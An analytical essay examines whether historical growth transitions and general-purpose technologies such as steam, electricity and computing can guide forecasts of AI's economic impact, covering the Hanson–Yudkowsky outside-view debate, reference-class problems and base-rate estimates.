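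Pomeranz's account depends on a windfall. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory* (2021) models the windfall as a large, one-time gain in land that lets some people leave farming for manufacturing. They get better at manufacturing with practice, and income per person starts to grow steadily. AI developers had a windfall too, in the text and images that people had put online for other purposes. It helped them train their systems, but it didn't relieve an economy-wide shortage as new land did.

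If the Industrial Revolution depended on a chain of lucky conditions, even less of it would carry over to AI. *The Industrial Revolution happened largely in one place*, an essay reposted on the blog Isegoria, points out that each invention in the sequence from coal to steam to textiles needed a workable design and a profitable use as well as a discovery. We have only one such sequence to study, so nobody can check which steps were essential.

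### The causes side by side

| Proposed cause | Evidence from the past | Counterpart in AI | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people have more ideas | Fairly good for the long rise in population, weak for the jump around 1800 | AI systems that do research, in numbers that output can pay for | Copies may think alike, and essential research tasks may still need people |
| Escape from a fixed input | Good for industry, doubtful for farming | AI does work that now depends on a slowly growing number of people | Labour has far more uses than land had, and energy or materials may soon become the limit |
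| Faster spread of knowledge | Weak, since science later sped up without a matching jump in growth | Systems that read widely and copy what they learn | Communication is already cheap, so experiments and adoption may set the pace |
| High wages and cheap coal | Disputed | High wages reward anyone who can automate work cheaply | The incentive is old, and only a fall in the cost of automation would be new |
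| Culture and institutions | Disputed, with several candidates at the right date | None that is new | They are already in place |
| Land from overseas | Disputed, with a model but only one case | Possibly the text and images online | That windfall trained AI but did not end a general shortage |

### When historians cannot settle the cause

Christiano complains that people "have way too many stories" to explain the jumps in growth since farming began. Several of these explanations could be true together. If any one of the causes was enough to speed up growth, AI needs to share only one. If industry needed coal, high wages, organised science and a large population all at once, AI would have to match them all or have substitutes for those it lacks.

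The theories about ideas and about land are rival explanations of the past acceleration, but whether either applies to AI depends on whether machines can replace people at nearly all work, including research. Choosing between them therefore matters less for AI than deciding whether the causes were peculiar to Britain. As an invented example, suppose someone treats the explanations as alternatives and gives 40% to ideas, 40% to the escape from land and 20% to causes peculiar to Britain. If they also think there is an even chance that AI can replace people in this way, the chance that AI shares the cause of the past acceleration is 40%, however they divide the 80% between ideas and land. Raising the British share to 60% lowers that chance to 20%. A purely British explanation would remove the precedent, but it wouldn't be evidence against an AI-driven jump.

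Not knowing what caused the past transitions weakens forecasts of the next jump's size more than other forecasts. Farming's 250-fold speed-up and industry's 60-fold one may have come from different mechanisms, each with its own limits. If ideas drove the change, the size of the next jump depends on how many useful new ideas AI researchers add. If growth sped up because land stopped limiting production, the size depends on what becomes scarce once labour no longer is. The growth record shows neither, so past transitions can support the possibility of another jump but give no reason to expect a factor of 60.

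## Can past cases guide a forecast when people disagree about which cases are alike?

A forecaster who doesn't know why growth sped up in the past can still base a forecast on how often it did so and by how much. In the same way, a commuter who knows that the drive usually takes 40 minutes can predict tomorrow's drive without a theory of traffic. But the method requires some agreement about which past cases resemble the new one, and for AI there is very little. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for years, mostly in 2008 on a blog they shared, and their exchange contains most of the arguments on either side.

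### Where the outside view works

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people planning a project think about its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called thinking about the details the inside view and looking at similar projects the outside view. *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing a school curriculum. To predict how long the work will take, the team can study the curriculum and its own members, or it can find out how long a reference class of past teams took.

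Yudkowsky describes some of the evidence in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

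These conditions are close to ideal for forecasting from past cases. There are many past cases, the same kind of person does the same kind of task each time, and nearly all the errors are optimistic. A new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, which is roughly what statisticians mean by exchangeable cases.

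The method fails quickly outside such conditions. Someone who always finishes shopping the day before Christmas can't conclude that they will finish writing a textbook the day before it is due. That example comes from Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), which also describes a success for the inside view. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier landings to average over, because they understood its parts precisely enough to calculate how they would behave. Nobody understands future AI systems that well, so the Moon landing gives little support to forecasting AI from its internal workings.

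### Which class does AI belong to?

Suppose 1,000 people watched a rodeo and only 20 bought tickets. Of the 10 Boy Scouts in the crowd, 9 bought one, and of the 3 Canadians, 1 did. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he bought a ticket is 2%, 90% or 33%, depending on whether we class him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises for people who think that probabilities are frequencies, and Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

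Data can settle disputes about which cases are alike when there are many forecasts to check. An insurer with two models of mortality can pick out the customers for whom the models predict different death rates, wait a year and count the deaths. At least one model will turn out to be wrong. Nobody can do this for the next growth mode, because there is only one case to wait for.

In the meantime people have put advanced AI into very different classes. The table lists some that Yudkowsky has collected.

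| Reference class | Who proposes it | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in the growth of the world economy | Hanson | Another jump, with output doubling in weeks or months |
| Steady improvement in computing | The inventor Ray Kurzweil | Computing keeps improving at its usual pace |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A commenter on the forum LessWrong | Nothing much happens, since such beliefs have a success rate of 0% |
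| Evolution by natural selection | The software developer Perry Metzger | Ruthless competition continues |
| The origin of life, and the arrival of human designers | Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | A break so large that past trends are a poor guide |

Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past cases resemble AI "reference class tennis". Each side can present its own class as the obvious one, and whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that AI turned out to be like the origin of life, farming, or a failed prophecy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the variety of "obvious" classes as a sign that people are extrapolating across too large a gap.

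### Hanson's case for the growth transitions

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson argues that things are similar only relative to a purpose. How easy a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass, while its merit as a wall decoration depends on its texture and colours. A mask with the same texture and colours is a good comparison for judging the hammer as decoration, but useless for judging how easy it is to carry. Calling a comparison superficial is therefore not an objection until someone has said what they want to predict.

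Hanson uses the economics of growth and innovation to predict how machine minds would affect growth. Economists have spent decades finding out which concepts help explain why economies grow, and in those terms he thinks the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are "relevantly similar" to AI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he points out that Yudkowsky's own scenario is also a sudden speed-up, driven by stronger feedback in a largely self-contained system whose abilities depend mainly on its knowledge. Much of that is also true of the world economy.

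Hanson also distrusts new concepts, because they are easy to invent and hard to judge until people have tried them on familiar problems. He writes that a distant and poorly understood future is "just the wrong place to try new things". In the IEEE Spectrum article he concedes that social theories are less testable than physical ones, but maintains that economists often have useful things to say about unprecedented situations.

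Hanson came to claim less for the growth record. *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) denies that any hidden law requires the transitions to have similar causes or to arrive on schedule, and describes them as a "useful if weak data-driven prior". He also uses the rarity of such jumps to argue against Yudkowsky. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, so one more, the ability of AI systems to redesign their own minds, is unlikely to start a jump unless growth economics gives a special reason to expect it.

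### Yudkowsky's objections

Hanson called the arrival of humans, farming, industry and AI "singularities". In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that to use one word for all of them "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there", and asked where the category came from. Hanson had said he thought of the category in terms of sudden speed-ups in growth.

That answer weakens the case that AI will speed up growth, but not every conclusion drawn from past cases. If a class consists of events that sped up growth, AI belongs to it only if AI speeds up growth, so membership can't be evidence that it will. The class may still be informative about what a speed-up would be like. Hanson uses it this way in 2013, when he takes Yudkowsky's scenario as given and asks what earlier jumps suggest about how widely people would share the gains. The objection also doesn't apply to his forecast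 of the next transition's date, since that forecast doesn't depend on what causes the transition.

Yudkowsky's second point is that people need a causal reason to group things together. Someone could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that it has killed other people, or by knowing how its poison, coniine, acts on the junction between nerves and muscles. A chemist could make this prediction the second way even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

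In his toolkit example, Hanson said that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is very awkward to carry. Anyone who imagines packing it will see that shape matters too, and will add it to the list. On Yudkowsky's account, choosing a reference class always depends on this sort of reasoning, so a person who takes the outside view has already taken an inside view in choosing the class, perhaps without noticing.

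### When the causes beneath a trend change

Yudkowsky's main example of a bad extrapolation is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Kurzweil once showed a graph in which a $1,000 computer first matches a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same curve. Yudkowsky asked why the curve would stay the same once minds a billion times as powerful could design the chips. Kurzweil answered on the spot that the trend would continue because of those minds.

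Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. Suppose human researchers double chip speeds every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, and the one after that 4.5, because each doubling would also double the speed of the research. This is hyperbolic growth with a B of 1, and the curve reaches infinity after 36 months.

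Yudkowsky accepts the direction of the 36-month figure but not the figure itself. He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people. They would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip. Factories and experiments might hold them up, since those don't speed up just because the designers do, but then the forecast would depend on them and not on the old curve.

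One objection is that computers already do much of chip design, and the doubling time did not shrink as they took on more of it. Perhaps the problems become harder about as quickly as the tools improve. Yudkowsky answers that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to design just when AI systems took over the research. But this assumes that the problems have not been getting harder all along, with better tools so far hiding the increase.

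The history of chips also shows that people who understand the causes of a trend can know what might end it without knowing whether somebody will find a way round the problem. Around 2004 the clock speed of processors stopped rising at its old rate, because smaller transistors leaked too much current and produced too much heat. The earlier trend showed no sign of this, but engineers had some warning. Robert Dennard and colleagues described one form of leakage in 1974, and the industry's 2001 roadmap included a warning that progress might stall within a few years. Yet the 2005 roadmap still showed clock speeds rising by about 17% a year, and its editors did not cut the figure to about 8% until 2007.

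The economist Robert Lucas made the general point about trends in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. Economists had found a stable relationship, the Phillips curve, in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. When the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the preferences, technology and limits on resources that produce such patterns.

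Yudkowsky argues that past patterns of economic growth might not hold with AI, because they held while minds stayed the same. When people invented farming, science and computers, they could use the proceeds to make better tools, but not to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. AI systems could make the equivalent changes to themselves. Hanson answered a similar argument in 2008 by observing that economies have always improved their means of improvement, which is true of tools and institutions but not of brains.

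The critique gives a reason to expect that an old pattern may break, but not whether growth would then be faster or slower. Yudkowsky's prediction of faster growth also depends on his view that faster minds add more than extra minds do, and that better-designed minds add even more, which he admits he holds informally. The critique is also stronger against Kurzweil than against Hanson, because Moore's law is a trend within one set of causes, whereas each of Hanson's transitions changed the causes of growth. A pattern that had held through several such changes might hold through another, but Hanson has only three speed-ups from which to identify such a pattern.

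### Are inside views any better?

Hanson usually replies that the alternative is worse. He and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this on a mailing list in 2005, where Yudkowsky held that an outside view requires cases that are close to independent draws from one distribution, and that no such cases exist for AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", just as simple linear formulas often beat experts' intuitions. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important problems as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

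Hanson suggested at the time that AI forecasts be compared with past predictions of events that the predictors called unprecedented. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who chooses this class already has a good idea of what they will find in it, and that one might as well collect predictions by people whose names end in N. This seems right, since nobody who takes an outside view of Christmas shopping has to search for a class that gives the desired answer.

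Hanson's better argument, in *Parsing The Parable* (2008), is that uncertainty makes it harder to choose a reference class, but also harder to choose the parts of a causal model and its numbers. Poor data alone are therefore no reason to prefer the inside view. Hanson adds that the two views are typically about equally valuable, and that he never called his own outside view the only one or the best.

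The experiments support Hanson less than he suggests. They show that people are too optimistic about when they will finish kinds of tasks they have done many times. A person forecasting the effects of AI may well be biased, but nobody has measured the direction or size of that bias, so we don't know how to correct for it. The results are a good reason to distrust a long, detailed story about how AI will develop, but not a reason to replace it with an economic doubling time of one to two weeks.

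Yudkowsky complained that such figures were too specific for what anyone knows, and that Hanson's original post dismissed objections in advance by telling readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception. Hanson thought it unfair to accuse him of trying to end an argument he had spent so long on. He was less certain than the post sounded. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of it failing at between a quarter and a half.

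### Where the two positions meet

Philosophers' accounts of analogy can accommodate both men's main points. Hanson's hammer example, like the example of the two Ford Mustangs, illustrates that the features that matter depend on the conclusion. Yudkowsky's demand for a causal reason resembles Hesse's condition that the shared features be causally related to the projected one. Bartha would also accept a strong correlation as the link, but a correlation across three transitions isn't strong. Norton would have both men look to the relevant science for a fact that covers the old cases and the new one.

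Hanson thinks that growth economics is that science. Kremer's equation for the growth of technology, which multiplies the number of people by their inventiveness, shows how far it can take the argument. AI could add inventors, make them more inventive, or both. But the historical record contains enormous changes in population and no clearly measured change in inventiveness, so it has barely tested the equation's assumption that doubling inventiveness has the same effect as doubling population. If Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in these terms, Hanson could keep his tested concepts, Yudkowsky could keep his point about minds, and they would be disagreeing about the size of an effect.

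Hanson and Yudkowsky already agree on a good deal. Neither accepts a list of resemblances as evidence. Hanson describes inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and Yudkowsky accepts that people can group cases when they understand the causes. Yudkowsky also says his own method gives only "weak, vague" predictions.

Some of the remaining disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky arises because they are forecasting different things. Hanson forecasts the growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky forecasts what a single AI system will be able to do after improving itself, and he insists that this thesis is separate from an economic speed-up. His more recent remark that growth will probably stay at 5% a year until catastrophe is consistent with that distinction. A reference class could be a good guide to economic growth and still be irrelevant to forecasting what such an AI system will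 be able to do.

### Using several classes

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, proposed combining reference classes instead of choosing between them. For example, someone might predict how much they will enjoy an Asian restaurant from its online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much they like Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has been most reliable. They can then adjust the prediction for details of the particular case, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. Muehlhauser also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there is more than one.

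Weighting sources by reliability is sensible for restaurants, where the visitor has eaten enough meals to know which ones to trust. For AI, the weights largely determine the answer. If time is counted in doublings of output, Hanson's transitions imply about a one in three chance of another within a century, while the class of failed prophecies implies a chance of zero. Equal weights give 17%. Giving Hanson's transitions four times the weight of the prophecies yields 27%, and the reverse yields 7%. The calculation usefully makes people state their weights, but they still have to defend them, which brings back the question of which cases are alike.

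The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went further in 2021 and advised people to stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He estimated that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. The other methods may be reasonable, but the experiments on shopping and essays did not test them, and calling them by the same name makes them seem better supported than they are.

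Yudkowsky doubted that the advice would help, because people would just say "reference class" instead. He proposed that an argument is an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. This rule is hard to apply to the growth transitions because one first has to know which features matter. The growth of animal brains, the spread of farming and the rise of industry are extremely different from one another, so AI might seem no more of an outlier than the rest. But if the feature that matters is who does the inventing, AI differs from farming and industry, which are identical in that respect.

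### Scoring the predictions

We can also judge the two approaches by who has been right so far. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through the book that collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, a live debate from 2011 and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. The table lists the five predictions that 1a3orn found easiest to judge.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction, according to 1a3orn |
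|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before software copies of human brains? | Slightly more likely not | Probably | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

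The post puts Hanson slightly ahead and concludes that forecasters should prefer concepts that have already produced successful predictions. So small a margin is weak evidence. The third and fourth questions are nearly the same, and commenters disputed the verdict on the third because language models cannot readily pass their internal representations to one another. Reversing that verdict would put Yudkowsky ahead. The post also leaves some questions open because neither man had made a clear enough prediction. None of the five questions concerns the date, size or speed of a growth transition.

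The reasoning behind Hanson's successful predictions is more informative than their number. He expected AI designs to become more alike, and so easier to share, because new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on a few. His examples included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. A forecaster can check that pattern against many past technologies, whereas Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode rests on three speed-ups.

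## What if other precedents point to slow change?

Many economists compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computing, rather than with the farming and industrial transitions. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), following Lipsey and colleagues, defines these as technologies that start with much room for improvement and are eventually widely used, for many purposes and in combination with many other technologies. There are more of them than growth modes, and the modern ones are much better documented. These precedents suggest that AI's effects will arrive late and will change growth by far less than a factor of 60.

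### How long the gains took

Crafts measured steam's effect by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. A new kind of machine contributes in two ways: workers have more of it to use, and its services become cheaper to supply. The first contribution is

share of national income that the machines earn × growth rate of the machines per worker

A young technology makes up a small share of the economy, so it adds little to economic growth however fast it spreads. Between 1830 and 1850, British railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year. Railway profits were only 0.6% of national income, so this added about 0.14 percentage points a year to economic growth.

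Steam started even more slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied no more power than its water wheels and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. High-pressure engines later cut coal use per horsepower by more than half, but textile mills could not run them economically until boilers improved in the 1840s.

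The table gives Crafts's totals for steam, including railways, and for information and communications technology in the United States.

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
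| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

In total, steam raised labour productivity by about 23% over 150 years, and computing raised it by about 30% over 28 years. Part of the gap exists because American statisticians give computers more credit for improvements in quality. Even after Crafts's rough correction for this, computing raised productivity about as much in 28 years as steam did in 150.

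The economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Nicholas Crafts compared computing with steam and electricity and found that its contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. "Perhaps the true paradox is that so much was expected of ICT", he wrote two years later. But American labour productivity growth less than doubled, from 1.36% a year in 1974–90 to 2.43% in 1996–2001, and the economist Paul Krugman writes that the boom faded disappointingly early.

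These figures leave out spillovers, such as the gains from firms clustering together when transport is cheap. They also don't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology, because people would have invested in something else instead. Crafts thinks spillovers from steam were negligible before 1850 and perhaps substantial afterwards. Including them would make steam's effect larger but wouldn't make it come earlier.

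Writers on AI cite electricity more than any other case. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* recounts how the economic historian Paul David used electricity in 1990 to explain the slow payoff from computers. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, electric motors still supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to pass half.

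The delay came largely from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Swapping the engine for one large electric motor saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, which often meant building a new factory.

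When the gains from electricity came, they were large. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a "productivity pause" of about three decades, when American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 it grew by more than 5% a year. If manufacturing made up a quarter of the economy, a rise of four percentage points in its productivity growth would add one point to national growth. Electricity is therefore good evidence that a technology's effects can come late, but poor evidence that they will be gradual once they come.

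The delays also seem to be getting shorter. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and the computing boom began about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Extending this series to AI gives different dates depending on the starting point. A lag of a dozen years would put AI's boom in 2024 if counted from the neural networks that revived the field in 2012, or in 2034 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Steam has no single lag either, since the published version of Crafts's paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts its peak effect about a hundred years after Watt.

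### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this record to AI. It distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a model that improves every few months can coexist with hospitals and law firms that change over decades, as dynamos coexisted with steam-era factories.

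Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay on AI as normal technology counts electricity and the internet as normal, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explain that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The essay offers a median expectation without probabilities and doesn't look beyond the coming decades. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Their argument is therefore compatible with a faster growth mode later.

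In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still held that people and organisations will set the pace of change, even though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI made discovery instant, a new drug would still take eight years, down from twelve.

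Trials may not always have to take as long as they do now. It is reasonable to ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. But these possibilities weaken the argument from precedent. If people can choose to shorten the slow stages, the forty years that electricity took are not a reliable forecast for AI.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which would speed up the first stage. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly. The result applies only to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

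The rapid uptake of AI is only weak evidence against a long delay, because a user count measures only how many people have tried a tool. Fang, Tao and Li (2025) point out in *Closer to Language than Steam* that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, whereas steam and electricity took decades to spread. But trying ChatGPT is comparable to a factory buying its first motor, and most of the delay in factories came after that purchase.

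### Labour and research

Critics usually reply that no earlier technology could do people's work in general. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. He or she suggests that developers could get there by paying people to record themselves at any task and training the next model on the recordings. Another critic, oliviahelens, concedes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

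Under Bartha's test, a difference between AI and steam weakens the analogy only if steam's small or late effect depended on that difference. The effect was small mainly because steam's share of national income was small. From 1870 to 1910, steam engines accounted for about 2.2% of income and railway profits for another 2.7%, whereas labour's share is more than half. If AI systems earned 2% of income and their number grew by 30% a year, they would add 0.6 percentage points to growth under the growth-accounting formula. If they earned 40% by doing work that people do now, the same expansion would add 12 points. AI's ability to replace labour is therefore a critical difference for anyone who infers from steam that AI's effect will be small.

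Steam's delay had more than one cause, but Crafts attributes much of it to the time engineers took to understand steam's potential when science was still primitive. Until about 1850, the theory of heat did not explain why high pressure worked. AI that does research could shorten this kind of delay. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, from technologies like the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects on growth last longer. The microscope's effect lasts because it made research itself more productive. They call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

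Computers have helped researchers for decades without a lasting jump in growth. For AI to be different, it would have to do most of the research, including the parts that now require a person.

The rest of the delay came from reorganisation, where AI differs less from electricity. AI can design a new factory, but it can't make an owner scrap a profitable old one or make a legislature change the rules on who may practise medicine. New companies built around AI could take business from old ones, as new factories did in the 1920s, but they would still need customers, permits and buildings. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical, and that machines would have to cook eggs, cut hair and calm crying toddlers before they could take it over.

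General-purpose technologies are therefore a better guide to how late AI's effects may come than to how large they may eventually be. How well they indicate the size depends on whether AI becomes able to replace people. While people still do most of the work, this ability is part of the neutral analogy, meaning we don't yet know whether AI differs from earlier technologies in this respect, and it becomes a known critical difference only once AI can replace them.

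### One revolution, several multiples

A forecast depends largely on which precedents the forecaster picks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three, and each points to a different outcome: nuclear technology suggests catastrophic risk, the Industrial Revolution suggests upheaval at work, and fifty years of computing suggest continuity.

Growth forecasts depend on the choice of precedent in the same way. In August 2026, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* gave two scenarios for AI. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth in world output per person settles at about 2.1% a year. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. The 4.1% comes from calibrating the model to three past industrial revolutions, which multiplied growth by about 2.3 on average (2.3 × 1.8% ≈ 4.1%).

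Hanson's method works the same way but starts from transitions that sped up growth more than a hundredfold. The next table applies each multiple to a world economy that doubles every 19 years, as it did between 2000 and 2019.

| Precedent | What sped up | Multiple | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third industrial revolution | World output per person | 2.08 | 9 years |
| Second industrial revolution | World output per person | 2.24 | 8.5 years |
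| First industrial revolution | English productivity | 2.5 | 7.6 years |
| First industrial revolution | British output per person | 15 | 15 months |
| First industrial revolution | World output, in Hanson's three-mode fit | 147 | 7 weeks |
| Farming | World output, in the same fit | About 250 | 4 weeks |

Three of these rows describe the same event. Their multiples differ partly because total output includes growth from extra people and machines, which productivity excludes. They also differ because a ratio becomes very large when the earlier growth rate is close to zero. The multiple of 2.5 compares English productivity growth in the early nineteenth century with growth in the two centuries before 1800. The multiple would be infinite if the comparison were with the period before 1600, when Bouscasse and colleagues found no growth.

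The third revolution's multiple is based on the claim that the digital revolution doubled the growth of world output per person. This is doubtful because American growth per person hardly changed when computers arrived, although the United States led in computing. Much of the rise worldwide probably came from poorer countries adopting methods that richer ones already had.

Which multiple to use depends partly on whether AI replaces labour. If AI mainly makes existing workers more productive, growth in productivity or output per person is the closer match. If AI systems add to the workforce as extra people once did, total output is the better measure, and the larger multiples become relevant. Those multiples are still unreliable, because they come from only two or three transitions.

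### The cases that nobody counts

Each case is in the table because growth sped up. Estimating how often major new technologies speed up growth also requires counting those that changed daily life but barely changed the growth rate.

Writing and printing are precedents for slow change. The growth record shows no new growth mode after either invention, and English productivity did not start to rise until about 150 years after Gutenberg. Fang and colleagues argue that AI is more like these inventions than like steam, because it also extends the mind, though they expect its gains to come faster than those of earlier revolutions. If writing and printing are the right precedents, they give less reason to expect a jump in growth than steam does.

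A new general-purpose technology can arrive without starting a new growth mode. Makrehchi lists seven events that came closest to a complete break with the past, including writing, printing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, but only one of them, the Industrial Revolution, began a new growth mode. Growth can also speed up without a new general-purpose technology. Krugman wants the great productivity boom after the Second World War to carry as much weight as electrification, because it happened without radical new technologies.

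A longer list of precedents gives a rough base rate. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar name about two dozen general-purpose technologies since the start of farming, including the domestication of plants, the wheel, writing, electricity and nanotechnology. If two of 24 started a new growth mode, the rate is about 8%. With so few successes, the usual 95% interval is wide, from 1% to 27%, and even that assumes the technologies are independent, although computers could not have come before electricity.

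The number of successes could also be higher or lower. Farming needed domesticated animals as well as plants, and industry needed the factory system as well as steam. Counting all four as successes would give a rate of 17%. But Crafts's figures cast doubt on whether steam started the industrial growth mode, since it added almost nothing to growth before 1830.

The denominator is even harder to determine. Railways and steamships could count as part of steam power, and cars and aeroplanes as uses of the internal combustion engine. Combining such entries might reduce the list to 16, which would raise the rate to 12.5%. Nanotechnology has hardly had time to show its effects, and in a 2004 paper Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas asked whether even electricity was a general-purpose technology. The list also leaves out inventions that people expected to transform the economy but that never came into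 wide use. If there were 24 of those, the rate would fall to about 4%. Someone assessing AI early in its spread should include these failures, because nobody could have distinguished them from the successes at that stage.

AI's particular features could justify a probability much higher than the 8% base rate. A probability of 8% means odds of 1 to 11, so raising it to 50% would take a feature that is 11 times as common among the technologies that started a growth mode as among the rest. The ability to do most human work might be such a feature, but no technology on the list had it, so we can't tell from the list how much difference it makes.

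## How abrupt and uneven were past transitions, and does AI look like their early stages?

Someone who is confident that AI will speed up growth still doesn't know how suddenly it would happen or who would benefit. How abrupt a transition is depends on how long people take to switch to the new way of producing things, and who gains depends on how easily latecomers can copy early adopters. Past growth rates contain little information about either, so a forecast of an abrupt or unequal takeoff must rest on other similarities between AI and past transitions.

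### Fast by which clock?

Farming reached Britain around 4000 BC, roughly 4,000 years after people in the Middle East took it up. It reached Australia only with European settlers. Industry took about two centuries to spread from Britain to South Korea. Hanson still counts both changes as abrupt because the economies they replaced grew so slowly. The table gives each change as a proportion of the doubling time before it, using Hanson's three-mode model, then applies that proportion to today's doubling time of 19 years.

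| Change | Time taken | Share of one doubling at the old rate | Same share of 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming's weight in world growth rises from a tenth to nine tenths (Hanson's fit) | 2,400 years | 1% | 11 weeks |
| Farming spreads from the Middle East to Britain | 4,000 years | 2% | 4 months |
| Industry spreads from Britain to South Korea | 200 years | 22% | 4 years |
| English productivity goes from its first steady growth to its faster nineteenth-century growth | 210 years | 23% | 4 years |
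| Industry's weight in world growth rises from a tenth to nine tenths (Hanson's fit) | 430 years | 47% | 9 years |

The last column ranges from weeks to most of a decade, and even that range assumes that the old doubling time is the right measure, though it is hard to see why it would be. Forager populations doubled only about every 220,000 years, but this had no bearing on how quickly a neighbour could learn to plant barley.

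The same changes look slow when measured by the doubling time that followed. In Hanson's fit, farming took over during 2.6 farming doublings, and industry needs about 23 doublings at the modern rate. If AI led to an economy that doubled every two months, those counts would imply a transition of between five months and four years. A doubling time of nine years would imply between 24 and 200 years. Farming took about 100 human generations of 25 years each, and industry took about 17.

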